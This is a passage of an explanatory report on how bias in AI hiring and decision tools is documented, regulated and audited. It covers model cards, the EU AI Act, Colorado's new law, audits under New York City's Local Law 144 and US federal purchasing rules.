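| Training data | 48,000 résumés that three US logistics companies received from 2021 to 2024, with their recruiters' decisions. Men sent 72% of them. |
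| Test data | All 1,000 people who applied from January to June 2026: 600 men and 400 women. The training data contain none of their résumés. |
| Source of the right answers | Two recruiters compared each résumé with the written job requirements, without seeing the scores or the applicants' sex. They agreed on 930 and settled the other 70 together. |
| Accuracy | 950 of 1,000 decisions matched the recruiters' (95%, with a 95% interval of 93.5% to 96.2%). |
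| Qualified applicants passed | 285 of 300 men (95%) and 114 of 120 women (95%). The margin of error on the difference is 4.6 points. |
| Unqualified applicants passed | 15 of 300 men (5%) and 14 of 280 women (5%). The margin of error on the difference is 3.5 points. |
| Selection rates | 300 of 600 men (50%) and 128 of 400 women (32%), an impact ratio of 0.64. |
| Known weakness | Of the 21 qualified applicants whom the screener rejected, 13 had gained their experience in the armed forces. |
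| Not tested | Results by race, age or disability, and whether changing only the name on a résumé changes the decision. |
| Changes since 4.1 | The screener recognises more forklift certificates. We repeated all the tests above. |

The counts are the most useful part because a reader can use them to calculate measures the provider left out, such as precision. The line on training data is a warning that the screener, which learned from recruiters' past decisions, may have learned their preferences too. An employer that often hires veterans can also see what to test before buying.

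### How completely developers fill in the documents

Most public model cards look more like the bad entry, though the figures depend on which models researchers count. Across all of Hugging Face, more than 60% of models have no card, and fewer than 15% report accuracy, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). Many of these models are probably experiments that nobody else uses.

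Popular models are documented more often, but their documentation often lacks detail. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 models with the most downloads in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% had some safety-specific fields. Only 183 cards (37%) contained any keyword from the category that covers harmful bias, and a disclaimer was enough to count. They found that safety sections often consist of phrases such as "may generate harmful content", with no description of the tests or of the failures that the developers saw.

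Other researchers read the cards instead of searching for keywords. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 by hand and found that about 74% gave no information about evaluation and only 4% gave details on bias, risks and limitations. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), about 60% of 100 cards covered bias and fairness, though often superficially. The gap on bias is too large to come from chance and probably reflects which models the researchers chose and how much text they required to count a topic as covered.

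*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the largest count, covering 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It used a program that turns a model's public information into a structured inventory. On average, the models got 19.5% of the available points for model-card information. About 17% had an entry for technical limitations and 10% for safety risks. Almost every model had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. These figures may be too low, because the program found no intended use or performance metric for any model, which suggests that it misses information that people can read. They are a better guide to what a buyer's software could extract from the cards than to what the cards contain.

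Widely used models don't necessarily have better documentation. Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety keywords in its model card. The number varied more by developer. Cards from Meta and Google had many such keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

These gaps carry over to commercial products. A provider may build a résumé screener on a free model whose developer trained it partly on another model's output. Developers rarely disclose this in a standard way, so the provider cannot tell whether the free model inherited bias or other behaviour from that other model. Chae and colleagues propose a template that would list these upstream models and describe safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

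They also found that only 21% of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Even where a policy exists, the licence can undermine it. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it, and most of the models carry the Apache licence, which lets people use them for anything.

Companies that sell access to closed models are not very open either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so effort explains a lot of the variation in scores. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

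*Model Hubs and Beyond* compared the completeness of model cards with model performance and concluded that documentation alone is not a reliable indicator of performance. A complete card mainly helps a reader notice that a model is unsuitable.

US rules already require a kind of model card for one type of product, certified health software that uses AI to support decisions. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares these cards to nutrition labels. ONC, the federal office that certifies the software, proposes ending the requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, as part of a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and reduce the burden on developers.

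### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires much more than a model card, but mostly for "high-risk" systems. These include tools for recruitment, such as the résumé screener, and for credit assessment. A chatbot that answers customers' questions usually isn't high-risk, though the company must tell users they are dealing with AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, gives the current requirements.

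Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train and test the system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the place and setting where deployers will use the system. A provider that trained its screener on American résumés would have to consider whether those résumés represent applicants in Poland. The provider must examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and identify any gaps in the data that keep it from complying. The act lets it use sensitive personal data for this work, under the conditions described earlier.

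Under Article 9, the provider must test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider therefore can't choose targets to fit the test results.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness means the system can handle errors and faults, such as a badly scanned résumé. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become data for later decisions. For example, a screener that learns from how well new employees perform gets no data on how the people it rejected would have performed, so its mistakes about them may go uncorrected.

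Article 13 covers the instructions for use that every deployer receives. These instructions must include the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also cover how people should oversee the system and interpret its output.

The technical file is longer and has different readers. The provider writes it before putting the system on the market, keeps it up to date and must be able to show it to the authorities for ten years. European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, and some of the information that a buyer would most like to see is required only there:

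| Information | Instructions for the deployer | Technical file for the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy and its metrics | Yes | Yes |
| Results for particular groups | "When appropriate" | Yes, where applicable |
| Metrics for potentially discriminatory effects | Not listed | Yes |
| Reasons why the chosen metrics are suitable | Not listed | Yes |
| Test reports with a date and signature | Not listed | Yes |
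| Changes to the system | Those planned at the first assessment | All relevant changes |
| Plan for monitoring the system after sale | Not listed | Yes |

None of these provisions sets a minimum accuracy or specifies which measure of bias the provider should use. The provider of the screener could report equal error rates and attribute the impact ratio of 0.64 to different base rates. Under Annex IV, the provider would have to justify that choice to the authorities, but an employer would see the justification only by asking for it.

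The act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but providers may have to keep the logs for only six months. An authority investigating a three-year-old complaint may therefore find the signed test report but no record of what the system did to the applicant, unless the deployer kept one.

Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the technical file. The 2026 amendment extended this option to what the EU calls small mid-caps. According to Orrick, these are companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

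### Starting dates and technical standards

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament voted to postpone them (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as a résumé screener, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

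Orrick explains that a stand-alone system put on the market before the starting date for such systems has to comply only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. (Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.) A provider could, in theory, sell a screener in November 2027 and never write the technical file. But commercial software changes so often that the exemption may not last long, depending on what counts as a substantial modification.

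Legislators blamed the delay partly on technical standards, which are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into procedures a company can follow. European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported this progress in July 2026:

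| Subject of the standard | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | European members had approved it, with publication expected that summer |
| Risk management, cybersecurity, logging, taxonomy | In public consultation |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished, comments under review |
| Bias | With the European Commission, public consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | With the European Commission, public consultation expected in September |

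After a standard is published, the Commission must harmonise it before companies can use it to demonstrate that they meet the act's requirements. The standard on bias was among the furthest from completion, although providers arguably need it most because Article 10 names no measure. A provider with no harmonised standard to follow must describe its own solution in detail in the technical file. The Commission's template for the monitoring plan is due by 2 September 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, only three months before the first high-risk rules start.

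### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Many providers already advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, as ISO 9001 covers how it manages quality. To get the certificate, a company has to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An outside certification body checks this, usually with a yearly visit and a full reassessment every three years.

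The certificate is evidence that someone at the company is responsible for looking for bias and that the company has a procedure for handling any they find. This has some value to a buyer, since a provider without such a process may not notice when an update makes its product worse.

But the standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups, and the auditors do not have to measure either. A company decides which risks it will accept. It could identify the screener's impact ratio of 0.64 as a risk, record why it accepts that risk, and keep its certificate. Two companies with the same certificate can sell products with very different error rates.

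A company can certify one department or product line and leave out the one that makes the screener, so a buyer should check the scope printed on the certificate and then ask for the test reports that the management process should have produced. The certificate also does not prove compliance with the AI Act, which has its own quality-management standard.

### Colorado's two laws

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but repealed it before it took effect. The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact every year. The act was due to start on 30 June 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed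 its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

Businesses had complained that the 2024 act was too complex, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the repealed duties "burdensome". *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls them "important safety and testing requirements". EPIC thought the repeal might make some or all of xAI's claims irrelevant, but Davis Wright Tremaine noted that xAI also planned to seek an injunction against the new law.

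The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and education. It covers tools that materially influence those decisions, for example by scoring or ranking people. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the developer of such a tool to give each deployer:

- a general statement of its intended uses and known harmful uses;
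- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks, and when not to use it;
- instructions for using and monitoring it and for human review;
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to the public.

Developers must also tell deployers about updates that are likely to change the tool's results, including changes to default settings. Lowering the screener's cut-off would probably count. Both must keep records for at least three years, and the developer's records must include version numbers and change logs.

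The list doesn't require accuracy figures, results by group or any testing, so a developer could comply without publishing a single number. The bad model-card entry above would still fall short, because it names no particular use and no limitations. Requiring disclosure only of "known" limitations also discourages testing for bias, since a developer that never tests has fewer limitations to disclose. State discrimination law, by contrast, encourages testing. The new law confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable for discriminatory decisions, divides liability according to fault, and cancels contract terms that shift a company's own liability for discrimination to the other side.

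Deployers must also tell the people affected that they use such a tool, which they can do through a prominent public notice with a link. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. It must also tell the person how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and which kinds of personal data it used. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the result, look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the tool's output.

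A rejected applicant could learn from this that version 4.2 of a particular screener gave her a low score because of a missing certificate, and then show that she has it. She would not learn whether the screener rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. A separate state privacy law comes slightly closer because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, it requires companies to state in their notices about profiling whether they have had the system evaluated for accuracy, fairness or bias.

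The new law will probably not cover some uses of language models, because it excludes tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer without scoring, ranking or recommending anyone. But Keita and colleagues found that models can describe men and women differently even in text that contains no score.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the documentation duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, to adopt rules on what the explanations must contain.

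## What does an independent bias audit check?

Most of the documents described so far are companies' own accounts of their products. An audit systematically checks such an account against criteria set in advance. Companies use the word for anything from a review by colleagues to a formal examination by outsiders, so a buyer told that a vendor has "audited" its tool should first ask who did the work.

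### Who does the checking

In an internal review, the provider's own staff check the system. They can see the code, the data and the failed experiments, and they can fix a problem before it reaches a customer. But the provider decides who else learns the results, and it may claim legal privilege over them, as the hiring-software company Workday has done with its bias tests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) also counts a review by paid consultants as internal unless strict rules protect it from conflicts of interest.

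In a buyer's review, the deployer checks the tool, usually before signing a contract. The deployer has good reason to look for faults and can test the tool on its own applicants, but seldom sees how it works internally.

In a third-party audit, someone outside both companies examines the tool. Cen and Alur use "third-party" only for auditors the audited company did not hire, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit group. They call an independent firm hired by the company an "external" auditor. Businesses often use "third-party" for both, so the term doesn't show who paid the auditor.

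An impact assessment can end with a ranked list of risks, but Lam and colleagues argue that an audit has to end with a verdict, so that readers can act on it.

### An audit against fixed criteria

Lam and colleagues, several of whom work for the audit firm BABL AI, model their method on financial auditing, in which an accountant compares a company's statements with published standards and gives an opinion. The criteria have to be public and precise enough for the auditor to decide from evidence whether the tool meets each one. For example, a criterion could require that two groups' true positive rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points.

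For the invented résumé screener in the first example, such an audit could go like this:

1. **Scope.** The auditor uses a questionnaire and interviews to establish what the screener does and which version the audit covers. Here it is version 4.2, for warehouse-supervisor jobs, with a cut-off score of 70.
2. **Access.** The auditor and the provider agree on what the auditor may see and do, such as reading all 1,000 applicants' records and running the screener.
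3. **Evidence.** The provider hands over its test report, the raw data and the records of how it chose its targets. The auditor checks that the 2-point target is older than the test results.
4. **Tests.** The auditor recalculates the rates from the raw data. The auditor also runs a random sample of résumés through the screener, to see whether the scores match those in the records, and asks the recruiters how they marked the applicants.
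5. **Opinion.** For each criterion, the auditor states that the screener met it, that it did not, or that the evidence is insufficient.

A careful auditor would report that the two true positive rates were equal among these 1,000 applicants, but that the sample is too small to guarantee the gap will stay within 2 points in future.

Auditors can run the tests themselves or check tests the company has already run. Lam and colleagues prefer the second approach for their framework. It costs less when the company has a competent internal team, and they argue that auditors may not judge their own tests impartially. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who only reads a company's evidence has no way to notice what the company left out, so repeating at least a sample of the tests seems worth the expense.

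### What each kind of access can show

| The auditor sees | What the auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past decisions | Selection rates and impact ratios, and error rates if the records include correct answers | Whether the same person would have passed with a different name |
| Answers to the auditor's own test cases | The results of paired tests, and how the tool handles rare or future cases | Why the tool behaves as it does, and what its developers intended |
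| Training data and code | Which groups the data leave out, where the "right answers" came from, and whether the tool uses something like a postcode | How employers use the tool |
| Company records | Which versions the company tested, what it knew and who approved the release | Whether the records are complete |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, which means they can send a system inputs they choose and observe the outputs. The company doesn't have to reveal its code, and the auditor can repeat the test after the provider rebuilds the model. The results are also firm evidence about the system itself, if the auditor gets the same version and settings as real users.

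An auditor needs more than a model's outputs to judge whether its developer followed good practice. In the model-card example, most of the qualified applicants the screener rejected were veterans. An auditor with black-box access could find this weakness by submitting pairs of résumés, one with military experience and one with civilian experience. An auditor who could also see the training data might then find that few of the people past recruiters chose were veterans. Only the provider's records could show whether it knew about the problem before it sold the tool, which may matter to a court or a regulator.

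Researchers disagree about how much access the law should require. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need to see the whole training process, partly because audits tailored to each system would be hard to repeat at scale. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, recommend wider access where it is feasible. They cite a proposal to let auditors run any test they like through a remote connection, without seeing the model's parameters. This would address much of the concern about trade secrets, though the company would still have to build and maintain the connection.

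### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Financial auditors have the same conflict, because the companies they examine normally pay them. Lam and colleagues accept such fees if there are strict safeguards. The options they list include banning auditors from selling other services to the same client, making them legally liable for false assurance, and letting the government choose the auditor. According to Cen and Alur, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, lets an auditor keep the same client for at most ten consecutive years.

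Bias auditors in hiring have fewer constraints. New York City's law disqualifies an auditor who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose and pay the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found that one New York auditor declared whether tools had "passed", even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Clients may have kept their failures private, so readers cannot tell from this whether the auditor was lenient.

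Even with an independent auditor, a company that controls the data and the choice of measure can influence the result.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

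The law applies to jobs at an office in the city, including part-time office work and remote jobs attached to such an office, and to employment agencies located there. The employer or agency must make sure the audit happens. A vendor may commission one for its customers but isn't legally required to.

The law covers a tool only if its output "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that rejects everyone who scores below 70 therefore needs an audit, but it would not need one if its recruiters used the score as one of three equally important factors. The law also doesn't cover software that searches for people who have not yet applied.

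Auditors must normally use records of real applicants. These can come from several employers, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on such a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city lets the auditor decide what "statistically significant" means. Auditors may not guess applicants' race or sex from their names.

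The employer must then publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

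The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result. An employer whose screener had an impact ratio of 0.64 could publish that figure and keep using the screener without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An Illinois law in force since January 2026, by contrast, prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that generally favours business.

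### The required ratios

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and all fourteen combinations. The city's rules include an example with 2,571 invented applicants, from which these rows come:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
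| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41% | 0.79 |

The auditor divides women's rate by men's, each racial group's rate by that of white applicants, and the rate for each combination of sex and race by that of white men, because men, white applicants and white men have the highest rates in their respective categories.

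Only one of the 23 ratios in the full example is below 0.8. It is the ratio for Native American women, a group of 17 people, and selecting one more of them would have raised it from 0.79 to 0.90. The auditor could also have left this ratio out, because the rules allow auditors to omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary still gives the group's size and selection rate.

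The impact ratio in the Hispanic row should be 0.84, not 0.97. Elsewhere, the example shows that the tool selected 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, which makes 172 of 395, or 44%. Anyone can find this error because the example includes the counts, which is a good reason to require them in real audits too.

### The rule for scores

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio compares these shares.

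This can miss a large disparity if the employer's cut-off is higher than the median. Suppose that 20 people apply, ten from each group:

| | Scores | Above the median (52) | At least 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 31, 36, 42, 45, 48, 58, 72, 78, 84, 91 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Group B | 30, 35, 41, 44, 49, 55, 57, 61, 66, 75 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Impact ratio | | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The audit would report perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only people who score at least 70, applicants in group A are four times as likely to get an interview. (With so few people the difference could be chance, but the same pattern among 2,000 applicants would give the same ratios.)

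Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, looked for this problem in real data on 77,460 candidates. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used a cut-off of 50. The researchers checked each model for bias by sex and by ethnicity, for 20 checks in total. In four of them, the median rule and the real cut-off gave results on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group.

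In three of the four cases, the median rule missed a ratio below 0.8. One model's ratio for candidates of two or more ethnicities was 0.85 by the median rule but 0.75 at the cut-off the company used. Another ratio differed only slightly, at 0.80 by the median rule and 0.79 at the company's cut-off. In the fourth case, the median rule wrongly flagged a ratio for Asian candidates that was just under 0.80 by the median but 0.91 at the company's cut-off.

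Filippi and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test every possible cut-off and report either the average impact ratio or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the candidates of two or more ethnicities, these figures were 0.83 and 65%, so the average alone would also have looked acceptable. The researchers agree that testing the employer's actual cut-off is better when it is known.

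The median has a practical advantage in a pooled audit because it gives one figure for employers that use different cut-offs. Because those cut-offs differ, the figure may not describe what happens at any of the employers.

### No test of accuracy

The only measure Local Law 144 requires is the impact ratio, so the auditor does not have to test whether a tool chooses the right people. With enough applicants, a tool that picked them at random would have impact ratios close to 1, which is better than the 0.64 of the accurate screener in the first example.

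Gerchick and colleagues found published audits whose "test data" consisted of made-up applicants with randomly generated scores, so these audits didn't measure how the tools treat people.

The law also doesn't require error rates, paired tests, or results by age or disability. Without error rates, an audit can miss a tool that passes equal shares of two groups but rejects more of the qualified people in one of them. An employer can do more than the minimum, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the groups on the city's list.

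### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) covers the law's early months. A team of 155 students searched for documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

This does not show that the other employers broke the law. If the students found no audit for an employer, it might not use such a tool, it might have decided that its tool doesn't meet the definition, or it might have posted an audit that the students missed. Outsiders cannot tell these cases from a violation, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

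They also point out that employers have a reason not to publish their audits. A violation can cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case that starts from a published ratio could cost far more. This may help explain why the published audits looked good. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8.

In another early study, Groves and others examined public comments on the draft rules and interviewed auditors. According to Gerchick and colleagues, they found that industry lobbying influenced the definition of a covered tool and the omission of disability, pregnancy and age. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed, and some feared that the vague rules would allow cherry-picking.

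Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Finding and processing them took hundreds of hours because the city has no central register. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

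In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This may be consistent with the earlier figure of 96%. If each ratio independently has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of containing at least one that low (1 − 0.96²⁰). All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined.

The biggest weakness was missing data. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's true selection rate could differ from the published one. If the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x people are of unknown group, then

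s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown people belong to the group and that the tool rejected them. The upper limit assumes that they all belong to the group and that the tool selected them. In the city's example, the sex or race of another 250 people is unknown. For Black applicants, the limits are therefore 170 / 640 = 27% and 420 / 640 = 66%. Dividing these by the white selection rate of 52% gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, compared with the published 0.84.

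Under these assumptions, which the researchers acknowledge are extreme, the true values of 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law does not require.

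Readers also struggled to tell which jobs and employers an audit covered. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of audits. Audits of HireVue's interview tools on the websites of JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seemed to use the same analyses. The law allows employers to pool data, so this may be legal, but JetBlue's audit may contain little information about JetBlue's applicants.

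The yearly requirement had mixed results. The researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new audits appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and some employers or auditors had replaced the old report at the same web address, so later readers could not compare the two.

### The State Comptroller's findings

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

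DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in the collection by Gerchick and colleagues.

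Nobody has yet proved the 17 potential violations. But the companies came from lists, compiled at Cornell University and the ACLU, of employers that had published audits. The comparison therefore doesn't cover employers that published none, where compliance could well be worse.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misdirected and never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP had written procedures for investigations and could get technical advice from another city office, but it hardly used either.

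Complaints are also a poor way to discover employers that ignore the law. On its web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. In its guidance, the agency asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never got a notice is unlikely to know.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The point about resources is reasonable, but the lack of evidence means little because most test complaints were misdirected.

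The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to:

- explain more clearly how to file a complaint, and track each one from start to finish;
- train staff in different divisions to handle complaints;
- consult the city's technology office and review audits more thoroughly;
- monitor whether employers renew their audits every year;
- use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents in its investigations.

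The agency declined to study why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the agency had this power and rarely used it.

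### Enforcement since the review

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published their study in June 2025. There still seems to be no public report of a fine, although a small one could easily go unnoticed.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the agency's enforcement in general has become more aggressive under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. It also reports that the agency has gained money and staff, which weakens the argument that it lacks the resources to look for violations.

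New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

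## What do buyers ask for, and how do they test it?

A deployer has the most influence over a provider before signing the contract. The US government's demands are the easiest to study because it publishes its purchasing rules. It is also the world's largest buyer of goods and services, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

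### The federal principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 in July 2025. The text, Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
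- **Ideological neutrality.** The model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Because the order makes an exception for visible judgements, a vendor can meet the transparency part of the second principle by publishing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. The order doesn't set a minimum score on tests of political slant.

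The principles also leave out most of the biases that matter in hiring and lending. They don't mention selection rates or error rates, and they apply to a résumé screener that doesn't use a language model only if an agency decides they should.

### OMB's two lists

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, turned the principles into purchasing instructions in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them a language model:

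- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox.

An agency that needs more, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also ask about:

- training, including standing instructions, content filters, work done outside the United States and changes made to comply with foreign rules;
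- evaluations, including the results and methods of bias tests such as paired political prompts;
- system-level controls, such as tools for adding instructions or making the model cite its sources;
- changes by third parties, such as a filter that a reseller added.

Where practicable, agencies should not demand the model's weights (its trained parameters). They lose little without them, because they can still test the model's answers.

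Neither list sets a passing standard for a vendor's answers. An agency could meet its obligation by making the minimum request, even if the vendor responded with a card as vague as the bad entry shown earlier. The contract gives agencies more leverage. They should make the requirements a condition of payment so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring warn that vendors could also face claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

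The memo doesn't bind national security systems or cover AI that contractors use incidentally for administration, and agencies don't have to apply it to models under free open-source licences. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### How the Department of Energy applied the memo

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers, asks for considerably more than OMB's minimum. A purchase goes roughly like this:

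1. The office that wants the tool assesses its likely impact, including the effects on civil rights and the bias tests it will need. A high-impact tool, such as one whose output is a principal basis for employment decisions, needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer as well as legal and cybersecurity review.
2. The invitation to bid states the intended use and the minimum accuracy. Bidders have to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias.
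3. Before anyone relies on the system, it must go through tests of accuracy, bias, security and robustness.
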